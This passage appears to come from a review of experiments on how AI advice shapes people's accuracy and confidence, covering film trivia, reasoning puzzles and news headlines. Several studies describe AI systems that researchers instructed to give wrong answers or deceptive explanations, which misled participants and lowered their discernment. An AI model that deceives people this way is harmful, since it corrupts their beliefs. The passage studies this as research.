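However, not all of the lost answers were things that people knew. The scoring was generous, and a person who had never seen *Momo* could correctly guess that the turtle was green. The researchers also accepted "a car" as the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The stored answers to that question were a Fiat 500, an Alfa Romeo and a Fiat 600, but the car is a Toyota Aygo. Someone who would have written "a car" could therefore lose the point by copying one of these answers. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record people's answers before they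 saw the advice, so they cannot separate lost knowledge from lost guesses. People working alone had low confidence, which suggests that there were many guesses.

Declined questions complicate the averages slightly. They seem to count as incorrect in the accuracy figures, which is why the comparison among answered questions is useful. The confidence question appeared even after people declined, and it's unclear what a rating means in that case. If everyone gave a rating of zero when they declined, average confidence in the answers they did give would be about 36 without the AI and 77 with it, so the gap would hardly change. Thirteen people, apparently all in the groups without AI, had no confidence score, but that is too few to matter much.

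People working alone were about as confident as they should have been. Their average confidence in their answers was between 30% and 36%, and about 34% of those answers were right. People with the AI were about 77% confident and right 10% of the time.

Wrong advice does not always raise confidence. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people questions about YouTube videos, which they could watch. Some people also had an AI assistant, and some of these assistants gave accurate answers for two rounds and false ones in the third. In that round, people who had not watched the relevant part of the video got only about 20% of their answers right. Yet average confidence was around 4.5 out of 5 with or without an assistant.

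The two results are compatible. People without an assistant could find the answers in the videos and were already confident, so their confidence had little room to rise. People in the film study had only their memories to rely on. In both experiments, people with a misleading AI were far more confident than their accuracy justified.

The deceptive assistant did much less harm to people who had watched the relevant part of the video, lowering their accuracy by only 5 to 9 percentage points compared with people who had no assistant. But people chose what to watch, and those who watched that part may have been more careful anyway.

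### Payments and penalties

When nothing is at stake, a wrong answer is no worse than "I don't know", so people may as well guess. In Studies 2, 3 and 4, the researchers therefore told about half of the participants that they would earn $0.10 for each right answer, lose $0.10 for each wrong one and get nothing for declining. Under this rule, answering earns money on average only if the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right.

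Study 3, with 843 people, repeated Study 2 with two changes. The researchers reminded people of the payments at every question, in case those in Study 2 had forgotten them. They also dropped the confidence ratings because they suspected that asking for a rating had encouraged people to guess. They were probably right, since people with no AI and no money at stake declined 17% of questions in Study 2 and 32% in Study 3. Study 4, with 853 people, kept the reminders but showed the AI's advice automatically.

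| | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the predictions that stakes would make people decline more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect. They did not find this weakening in any of the three studies. In Study 3, stakes raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, but the difference between these increases could easily be chance. In Study 4, the increases were 5 points without AI and 6 with it, and only the increase with AI was statistically reliable. In Study 2, stakes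 had no clear effect on declining in either group.

The researchers conclude that AI and stakes act largely independently, but that depends on measuring the increases in percentage points. With money at stake, the rate of declining rose from 2% to 8% when people had the AI, and from 32% to 41% when they didn't. The first is a fourfold rise, and the second is a rise of less than a third. In relative terms, stakes had more effect when the AI was available, which is the opposite of the prediction. People with the AI and money at stake still declined far less often than people who had neither.

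Stakes did more for accuracy, raising the share of right answers among people with the AI by 6 to 7 percentage points in all three studies. One reason is that people asked for advice less often. Out of a possible six requests, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.9 in Study 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. In Study 4 everyone saw the advice, so people must have rejected it more often.

They may have done so by looking up the answers, since they took part online and nobody recorded whether they used a search engine. But stakes did not improve accuracy among people without the AI in Studies 3 and 4, who could also have used a search engine. Stakes probably made some people trust their own memory or guess over the AI's answer instead.

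Even so, following the AI would have cost people money. Under the payment rule, the average person with the AI would have lost 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 to 7 cents for the average person without it. Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue from the effect of stakes that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity to do so. But people in Study 2 who had both the AI and money at stake were 73.5% confident on average, which is high enough to make answering the right choice. This suggests that they were willing to use their judgement, but that the AI's answer had misled them about how likely they were to be right.

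### Answers that nobody asked for

Study 4 most closely resembles using a search engine. The AI's answer appeared beside each question, whether or not the person wanted it. Without stakes, people declined 1% of the questions and got 7% right, compared with 2% and 11% in Study 3, where they had to ask for the AI's advice. The similarity is not very surprising, because people in Study 3 asked for advice on almost nine questions in ten.

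The comparison with money at stake is more informative. In that condition, people in Study 3 didn't consult the AI on about a quarter of the questions, while people in Study 4 could not avoid it. Yet the share of right answers was almost the same, at 16% in Study 3 and 14% in Study 4. Perhaps the people who chose not to ask were mostly those who would have ignored the advice anyway.

Unrequested answers are now common. In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-generated summaries at the top of many search pages. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an analysis of browsing data, found that people clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people used different search interfaces to answer yes-or-no questions about health, and they were right less often when an AI Overview contained a wrong answer.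 This suggests that the effect on accuracy extends beyond film trivia and beyond cases where the AI is the only source on the screen.

The timing of an unrequested answer may also matter. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people descriptions of Amazon products, followed by an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. The AI summaries swayed people's opinions of a product more when they came first, while the reviews were about equally influential either way. People also tended to underestimate how much the summaries had affected them. These were opinions about products such as dog leads and bin bags, so the result may not apply to factual questions. But in Study 4 the advice appeared with the question, before people could think of an answer, and it might have done less harm if it had appeared a minute later.

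### Figures that the press combined

The most widely repeated numbers come from several of these studies. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that willingness to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The "I don't know" figures come from Study 1b, the accuracy figures are averages over the people without stakes in Studies 2, 3 and 4, and the confidence figures come from Study 2 alone. *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, repeats the falls in "I don't know" and in accuracy and adds that confidence more than doubled, as if all three results came from one study.

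In Study 2, where people's confidence more than doubled, those without the AI declined only 17% of the questions. The drop from declining nearly half of the questions to declining almost none did not occur in that study.

The Next Web also reported that payments raised the willingness to admit ignorance from 3% to 8%. The 3% is from Study 1b, which had no payments, and the 8% is from Study 3, where the figure without stakes was 2%. The reported rise in accuracy from 9% to 16% matches the average over Studies 2 to 4.

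### Whether people should have known better

Deferring to the AI on the film questions did harm, but it was not necessarily unreasonable, because participants had no way of knowing that this model was so bad at this task. They received no record of its past answers and saw only one of the three stored answers to each question, so they could not notice that the model contradicted itself.

People working alone in Study 2 were about 30% confident. Anyone that unsure had good reason to use an AI's answer if they thought the AI got even half of such questions right. Being 76% confident in that answer is harder to defend, though 76% would be a fair estimate for a more accurate model.

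Better models already existed. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put the same six questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and each got all but the one about Monica's car right, by the researchers' own list of acceptable answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did less well; one of its wrong answers was that the turtle's shell was purple. Most people working alone got only one or two right, so they would have done much better by deferring to either of the stronger models. The researchers say that they weren't trying to estimate how accurate AI assistants are in general, and that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

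The experiments also do not show why people stopped declining to answer. People may have trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer when one was already on the screen, or mistaken a fluent answer for a reliable one. All of the stored answers were fluent, so the experiments cannot show whether a clumsy or hesitant answer would have had less effect.

There is some evidence that part of the problem was that people didn't know how good the AI was. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell who was lying, with help from an AI adviser. When the adviser was poor and nobody had told them so, they did worse than they would have alone. Their accuracy recovered once they learned how often the adviser was right.

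## Reasoning problems with an assistant that is right half the time

A reasoning problem, unlike a question about the colour of a uniform in a film, contains everything needed to solve it, so people can check an AI's answer themselves if they make the effort. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers to such problems. Most participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be wrong about half the time.

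### The problems and the assistant

The problems came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist an answer that comes to mind quickly but is wrong. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents, so the bat costs $1.05 and the total is $1.10.

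This item is difficult because it has a tempting wrong answer, not because of the arithmetic. In *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people made more mistakes on it than on a speed-and-distance question that needs calculation but has no such answer. Shaw and Nave used seven reworded items because many people already know the originals.

The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and appeared in a chat window inside the survey. People could ask it as much as they liked or ignore it. For each question, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. On the bat-and-ball problem, for example, it would answer either 5 cents or 10 cents. Without these instructions, GPT-4o would probably have solved most of the problems, so people had some reason to trust it.

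### What right and wrong advice did

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory, where 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the assistant. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was giving correct answers and 31.5% right when it was giving wrong ones. These figures include the nearly half of questions on which people never opened the chat. When they opened it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

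Constantin (2026) reported in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, but did not mention that this figure covers only the questions on which they consulted the assistant. People consulted it on 53% of the questions where it would have been wrong, so they accepted its wrong answer on about 42% of all the questions where it would have been wrong.

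The 80% figure also overstates the harm, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without the assistant. People working alone got 54% of the questions wrong, and most wrong answers on this test are the tempting one. Someone who thought "10 cents", asked the assistant and was told "10 cents" would count as having followed wrong advice.

Shaw and Nave did not record people's first answers, so we can't tell who changed their minds. But they assigned people to the assistant at random, so we can roughly estimate how often it led people to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Accuracy was 14.3 percentage points lower when the assistant was wrong than when people had no assistant. If the assistant affected only the 53% of questions on which people consulted it, accuracy on those questions fell by 14.3 ÷ 0.53, or about 27 points. People adopted about 80 of every 100 wrong answers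 they got from the assistant. By this estimate, about 27 of those replaced a right answer, and the other 53 probably replaced a wrong one.

People who consulted the assistant when it was wrong got at most 20% of those questions right, so on their own they would have got at most about 47% right. Because of the wrong advice, they still lost more than half of the answers they would have got right.

The estimate also suggests that people, who chose when to ask for help, did not ask mainly when they were stuck. If they had, they would have had few right answers to lose, but 47% is almost exactly what people scored without the assistant, and a similar calculation for right advice also gives about 47%. In Study 2, people who rarely used the assistant were no more accurate than people without it, and they scored about the same on an intelligence test as those who used it more. This may be because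 the tempting wrong answers feel right, so people who feel no need to ask have often fallen for one.

### Cognitive surrender and "System 3"

Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add a System 3 for reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. They define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on one's own intuition and deliberation.

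Psychologists already used the term cognitive offloading for handing part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator or a satnav. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from handing over the reasoning in students' maths. A student with a calculator still has to decide how to solve the problem, whereas a student who copies a chatbot's solution does not. Another existing term, automation bias, covers the mistakes people make when they follow an automated aid that is wrong or miss something because the aid did not flag it. Shaw and Nave use surrender more broadly, to mean a general tendency to let the AI do the judging.

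The distinction between surrender and offloading is useful, but Shaw and Nave's experiments are not a good test of it. Across the three studies, people who consulted a wrong assistant adopted its answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. In another 20%, people rejected the advice and answered correctly, which they count as offloading. In the remaining 7%, people rejected the advice but were still wrong. This classification uses only the final answer, so someone who read the explanation carefully and fell for the same trap would count as having surrendered, and someone who ignored the assistant and solved the problem alone would count as having offloaded.

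The right advice is better evidence that the AI overrides intuition, because the wrong advice agreed with intuition. People followed the right advice 93% of the time, although about half of them would have been wrong on their own, so many must have dropped an answer that felt right or never formed one. If the assistant had sometimes claimed that the ball cost 20 cents, the experiments could have tested whether people also accept a wrong answer that doesn't tempt them. That would be closer to the case of the parent who is fairly sure that starfish have no brain.

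The experiments also provide little evidence that AI should count as a separate "System 3" alongside intuition and deliberation. They had no comparison group that got the same answers from a person or a book, so they can't show that people treat AI differently from other sources. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, describes them as arguing that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Shaw and Nave do say that surrender can be sensible when the AI is better at the task.

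### Thirty seconds per question

Study 2 tested whether time pressure makes people rely on the assistant more. All 485 participants had the assistant on every question except one, which the researchers picked at random to see how people did alone. About half had 30 seconds per question, and the rest had no limit.

Time pressure lowered accuracy by about the same amount with or without the assistant, from 47% to 33% on the question without it and from 52% to 39% on the others. People with a time limit did not consult the assistant more, and when they did consult it, they followed wrong advice 72% of the time, compared with 75% for people without a limit. Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to increase reliance on the assistant, but these figures show no increase.

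When the assistant was correct, people under time pressure who consulted it at least twice got 71% of questions right, about twice the 34% scored by those who hardly used it. When it was wrong, the people who consulted it at least twice got only 12% right.

### Payment combined with feedback

In Study 3, the researchers offered about half of 450 online participants $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after each question whether they had been right. The others got neither payment nor feedback.

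| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed right advice, if they asked | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice, if they asked | 80.0% | 57.7% |

People who received payment and feedback rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for those who did not. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of the assistant. Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduced surrender by making people think harder.

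The top row of the table suggests a less encouraging interpretation. People with payment and feedback were also much better at solving the problems alone, so they had more right answers to lose. A wrong assistant lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points, compared with 12 points for the others. Both groups therefore lost a little under 30% of the right answers they would have given alone. Payment and feedback seem to have helped people solve problems, but not to have made them any less likely to lose a right answer when the assistant was wrong. This comparison is rough because the figures without the assistant come from a single question per person.

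The experiment also cannot separate the effects of payment and feedback, since everyone got both or neither. Each seems to help a little on its own. Payment made people with the misleading AI somewhat more accurate in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, and feedback made students in Jones and colleagues' experiments less willing to follow a bad adviser.

### Who resisted wrong advice

After the problems, people filled in questionnaires about their trust in AI and how much they enjoy effortful thinking, then took a two-minute intelligence test. Shaw and Nave combined the three studies and looked at the questions where people had consulted the assistant and it was wrong. They compared the odds that people adopted its answer with the odds that they rejected it and answered correctly.

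Trust in AI had the strongest link with these odds, which were more than four times as high for people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust. The odds were roughly half as high for people who scored one standard deviation higher on enjoyment of thinking, and nearly two-thirds lower for people who scored that much higher on intelligence.

These results don't show that trust caused people to follow wrong advice. People answered the trust questions at the end, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the assistant. The intelligence result may mean only that people who are good at such problems more often know the right answer, which makes bad advice easy to reject. That result was also less consistent than the trust result, since in Study 2 alone neither intelligence nor enjoyment of thinking reliably predicted whether people followed the assistant.

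### How much of the extra confidence was justified

At the end of Study 1, people with the assistant rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not reliably less confident.

Some of this rise was justified, because people with the assistant got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 46% for those without it. Right advice helped people more than wrong advice hurt them. Copying the assistant every time would also have been slightly better than the average person working alone. But the assistant added about 6 points of overconfidence, since people with it were overconfident by about 26 points and people without it by about 20.

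It added even less in Study 3, where people rated their confidence after each question. Their average rating was 77.5% without the assistant and 82.2% with it. Accuracy also rose, from about 53% to 56%, so people were overconfident by about 25 points without the assistant and 26 with it.

These averages understate how overconfident people were when the assistant was wrong. In Study 3, people showed no clear difference in confidence between questions the assistant got right and those it got wrong, but they answered 74% correctly when it was right and 38% when it was wrong. If they were about 82% confident in both cases, they were overconfident by 8 points when the assistant was right and by 44 when it was wrong. Their confidence was still somewhat related to their accuracy, as the odds of a correct answer were 22% higher for each additional 10 points of confidence.

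The choice of wrong answers may explain part of this. When the assistant gave the tempting answer, it often matched what a person already thought, which would have reassured them.

### Planning an event with AI advice

In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, people rated their confidence only once, at the end. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had people rate it before and after each task in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. People planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and rated their confidence in their own planning from 1 to 7. The advice was a plan written in advance by GPT-4, from which the researchers had removed one or more important steps.

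In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice, and they looked at it for 81% of the events. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to get advice on two of the four events or on none.

The second experiment is the better test of the effect of advice. People who got advice covered 56% of the steps in a model plan, while people who planned without advice covered 44%. But those who got advice included only 18% of the steps that the researchers had removed from it, while the others included 25%. GPT-4 both wrote the advice and scored the plans, so it may have favoured plans that resembled its own.

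Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice increased people's confidence in themselves, but their figures only weakly support this. After the task, people with advice were on average no more confident in themselves than people without it. The later ratings of people with advice depended less on their earlier ones, but this result was only just statistically significant. It could also happen if advice reassured people who had started out unsure and made others less sure of themselves. Advice clearly raised people's confidence in the AI. It had no detectable effect on how confident people felt about the final event, which everyone planned without help.

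When the second experiment assigned advice at random, people who were more confident in themselves wrote more complete plans, and there was no sign that advice weakened this link. In the first experiment, among people who chose to see the advice, the more confident ones wrote slightly less complete plans. This seemed to show that advice damages calibration, but it may reflect the kind of people who asked for advice. They also gave their confidence ratings before seeing the advice, so the ratings can't show whether it made anyone overconfident.

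### Students who felt they understood

A chatbot may also make people feel that they have learned something when they haven't. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested this with 85 participants, most of them university students. Each used one of four chatbots to learn an academic concept and solve a puzzle about weighing coins. The standard chatbot gave full answers. Another asked people to explain the answer in their own words, a third challenged them with counterarguments, and the fourth gave hints.

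After learning the concept, people who used the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3 on a test. Those who had to explain the concept back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. Eleftheriou and colleagues conclude that explaining the concept back brought people's confidence closest to their actual understanding.

This is plausible but uncertain, because each group had only about 20 people and the difference in test scores was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The clearest result was that people who got hints did better on the coin puzzle than people who used the standard chatbot. The three special versions also offered summaries and quizzes, which may have helped.

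Everyone in this study worked with AI, so it cannot show that the standard chatbot made people overconfident. They might have been just as overconfident after reading a textbook.

### When calibration improved

AI can also bring confidence closer to accuracy. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), people with little biology experience worked on very hard biology problems, some with access to several leading language models and others with only the internet. Both groups were badly overconfident, but at every level of confidence above 40%, people with AI were right more often than those without it. When people said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it.

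They were also more confident on average, so the improvement came from better answers rather than greater caution. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Only 57 people took part, so the exact figures are uncertain. But nobody had instructed these models to be wrong, and on many of the problems the models alone scored higher than the people using them.

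## False explanations of true and false news headlines

Someone who changes a correct quiz answer may only have been guessing, so to test whether an AI makes people doubt the truth, researchers can instead ask how strongly they believe a true statement before and after the AI calls it false. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) did this with news headlines and 589 Americans.

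### How the experiment worked

Each person rated 20 headlines from a set of 28 on a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict on the headline and could change their rating. Of the 28 headlines, 17 were true, such as "Biden Visits U.S. Troops in Poland", and 11 were false, such as "Fauci Awarded Nobel Peace Prize".

About half of the people saw only the verdict, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE". The other 300 also saw a one- or two-sentence explanation. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, complete the phrases "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for each headline. They then picked the most relevant and least repetitive results. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Danry and colleagues call these deceptive and the correct ones honest. People learned only at the end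 that some of the feedback had been deceptive.

The preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), has larger totals of 1,192 people and 23,840 ratings because it includes a separate group who rated trivia statements. The published results cover only the 11,780 headline ratings.

### Belief in true and false headlines

The table shows average ratings. Danry and colleagues report the ratings after each kind of feedback and the average size of the changes. Based on those figures, the starting ratings were about 3.3 for true headlines and 2.0 for false ones.

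| | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Before any verdict | about 3.3 | about 2.0 |
| After an honest verdict alone | 3.62 | 1.68 |
| After an honest verdict with an explanation | 3.77 | 1.61 |
| After a deceptive verdict alone | 2.61 | 2.39 |
| After a deceptive verdict with an explanation | 2.36 | 2.64 |

Deceptive explanations lowered belief in true headlines by about 0.9 points, from slightly above the middle of the scale to clearly below it, and raised belief in false headlines by about two-thirds of a point. People then believed the false headlines slightly more than the true ones. Their discernment, which is belief in true headlines minus belief in false ones, fell from about 1.3 points before they saw any verdict to −0.3. Honest explanations raised it to 2.2.

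About half of the AI's verdicts were honest, so the good and bad effects partly cancelled out. Averaged over honest and dishonest verdicts, people were still worse at telling true headlines from false ones than they had been on their own. Their discernment fell to about 0.9 points if they saw explanations and 1.1 if they saw only verdicts.

The AI's verdict lowered people's belief in true headlines more than its explanation did. Labeling a true headline "This is FALSE" lowered belief in it by about 0.7 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another quarter of a point. If people had believed the AI mainly because its prose was fluent, the explanation should have made a larger difference.

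In the paper's text, the falls in belief for true headlines look much larger, at 1.72 from the verdict and a further 0.72 from the explanation. These figures come from a statistical model and measure the difference between deception's effects on true and false headlines. Deception lowered belief in true headlines and raised it in false ones, so the figures combine both effects and overstate the fall for true headlines.

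### Whether deception persuades better than honesty

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. Ratings of true headlines moved by an average of 0.94 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.54 after an honest one. For false headlines, the averages were 0.68 and 0.39. The researchers suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional.

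A simpler reason is that people already leaned towards the truth, so honest explanations often told them what they thought anyway. The scale also left honest explanations less room to change ratings, since a false headline that starts at 2.0 can fall by only one point but rise by three.

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2022) found no such advantage for deception in an earlier experiment with 128 people and 14 headlines. The researchers scored each rating from 0 to 100% by how close it was to the truth. For true headlines, the average was 53% before any explanation, 84% after an honest explanation and 42% after a deceptive one. For false headlines, the averages were 63%, 79% and 26%.

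In that experiment, people changed their ratings most when an explanation supported a headline, whether or not the headline was true. Ratings of true headlines fell by only 11 points when the explanation called them false. In the 2025 experiment, explanations that called true headlines false had the largest effect. Both studies used so few headlines that these differences may depend on which ones the researchers chose.

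The 2022 experiment also labeled the explanations as coming from a human fact-checker for some people and from an AI for others. The label made no detectable difference to accuracy or trust.

### What made the explanations convincing

The deceptive explanation of the headline about Biden's visit to Poland was that he had never visited troops there, followed by "He has visited troops in Germany who may be deployed to Poland." This second sentence makes it plausible that the headline got the facts wrong, because readers who vaguely remember a presidential visit to troops in Europe can keep that memory and change only the country. The honest explanation was only that Biden had been in Poland in March, which does not show that he met any troops.

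The denial also has the advantage of being logically valid. If Biden had never visited troops in Poland, the headline would have to be false. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid when its truth would guarantee the verdict. A deceptive explanation can be valid and still be wrong because its facts are false.

An invalid explanation doesn't show whether a headline is true or false, even if all its claims are true. For instance, one true headline reported that Biden's approval ratings had plummeted. The explanation for calling it false was that a conservative group had paid for the poll, but a poll with a partisan sponsor can still be correct.

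People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanations supporting them were invalid. Belief in these headlines averaged 2.58 with valid explanations and 2.35 with invalid ones. For true headlines, validity made almost no difference (2.48 and 2.46). This may be because people need less of an argument to doubt a headline than to accept an unlikely one. For example, learning that a partisan group paid for a poll is a fair reason to be less sure of it.

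Danry and colleagues' results give little support to their hope that teaching people to spot bad logic will protect them. They found no protection for belief in true headlines, and their result for false headlines is doubtful. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were for different headlines, and only four of the 11 false headlines had a valid one. The false headlines with invalid explanations included some of the wildest, such as one reporting that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay. People may have rejected these whatever the explanation. The analysis also seems to include people who never saw an explanation, since it covers all 11,780 ratings.

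In a further analysis in the preprint, people believed true headlines slightly less when the deceptive explanations were easier to read, with belief falling by 0.01 points for each additional point on a 100-point readability scale. This result was barely statistically significant, and reading ease had no detectable link with belief in false headlines. Longer deceptive explanations reduced belief in true headlines less. The researchers ran these analyses after seeing the data, and with only 17 deceptive explanations of true headlines, a single explanation could have changed the results considerably.

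### Reflective thinking and prior knowledge

People also answered three questions from an extended version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, the source of Shaw and Nave's reasoning problems. Those who scored higher were not clearly better at resisting deceptive feedback, with or without explanations. Reflection probably helps more with reasoning problems than with headlines, because someone who distrusts the AI can solve a reasoning problem themselves but can't work out whether a reported event happened just by thinking about it.

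Prior knowledge did not clearly protect people from deceptive feedback. Participants rated their knowledge of each headline's topic from 1 to 5. Those who felt more knowledgeable gave true headlines higher ratings, both before and after deceptive feedback, but the feedback lowered their ratings by about as much as everyone else's.

Danry and colleagues report that people who felt knowledgeable were more susceptible to deceptive explanations of false headlines. After honest feedback, these people believed false headlines slightly less than others did. After a deceptive explanation, that advantage mostly disappeared, but they did not believe the headlines more than others did.

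Self-rated knowledge is also a poor measure of what people know. On average, people rated their knowledge at 2.28 for true headlines and 2.71 for false ones, so they felt better informed about events that had never happened. A short test on each topic would have shown whether real knowledge helps.

### ChatGPT as a fact-checker in 2023

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate ones like GPT-3's wrong verdicts. They asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, whether each of 40 political headlines was likely to be true, and showed people its replies next to the headlines.

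| | ChatGPT called it true | Unsure | ChatGPT called it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT was good at identifying false headlines but recognised few true ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%, counting "unsure" answers as wrong.

In one part of the study, 247 people saw these fact-checks and 241 saw only the headlines, and all of them said whether they believed each headline. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who saw the fact-checks than among those who didn't (95% confidence interval, about 7 to 19 points). Belief in the two false headlines for which its verdict was uncertain was 9 points higher.

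DeVerna and colleagues found that discernment between true and false headlines was 4.5 percentage points lower with ChatGPT's fact-checks, though this difference could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 false headlines, but this did not clearly improve discernment, perhaps because people already doubted those headlines.

Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. The comparison with ChatGPT unfairly favors these fact-checks for two reasons. They gave clear and correct verdicts on every headline, so their advantage may have come from accuracy alone. The researchers also collected responses to them in 2024, about a year after the other responses, when people had had more time to learn which stories were true.

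Other people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks. Those who looked were 29 points more likely to believe the false headlines ChatGPT had correctly rejected. People may have checked stories they already believed, so this does not show that the fact-checks increased belief.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The model could not search the web, and many of the headlines were about recent events missing from its training data. In PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines study finds*, DeVerna calls that version of ChatGPT "now outdated".

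### Newer fact-checkers

People still respond to wrong verdicts when they come from a newer model than GPT-3.5. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 people rate their trust in political headlines, discuss them with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 with live web search, and rate them again. The researchers gave each chatbot a left-wing or right-wing slant and limited it to news outlets on that side. Correct fact-checks raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the person's. But wrong and inconclusive fact-checks also changed people's trust.

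In psychology, the tainted truth effect is the loss of belief in accurate content after a mistaken warning. How much it matters depends on how often fact-checkers make mistakes and how many people use them. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.7 million English-language fact-check requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity on the social network X between February and September 2025.

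According to *@Grok Is This True?*, when Grok and Perplexity assessed the same post, one called it true and the other false in 13.6% of cases. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. But the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so many of these disagreements were probably about hard cases.

Warnings about misinformation can make people doubt false claims more without making them doubt true ones. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), people rated how believable claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. A briefing on misinformation lowered the average rating for false claims from 3.03 to 2.80, while the average for true claims stayed at about 5.1.

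### A month of discussing the news with an AI

An AI that corrects people's mistakes might also teach them to judge news for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 67 participants over four weeks. Participants judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or generated by AI.

In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, people judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o with web search, and the researchers had instructed it to persuade people of the correct answer. They had also removed in advance the six items it got wrong, so its advice was close to perfect.

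Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the chatbot. People who had been wrong changed their answer in 81% of conversations, and people who had been right kept theirs in 99%. The help did not carry over to new items, and unaided accuracy immediately after the conversations was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

The fall came almost entirely from fake items. Accuracy on these dropped by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. People accepted more of the fake items, but unlike the wrong fact-checks, the conversations did not make them doubt real news.

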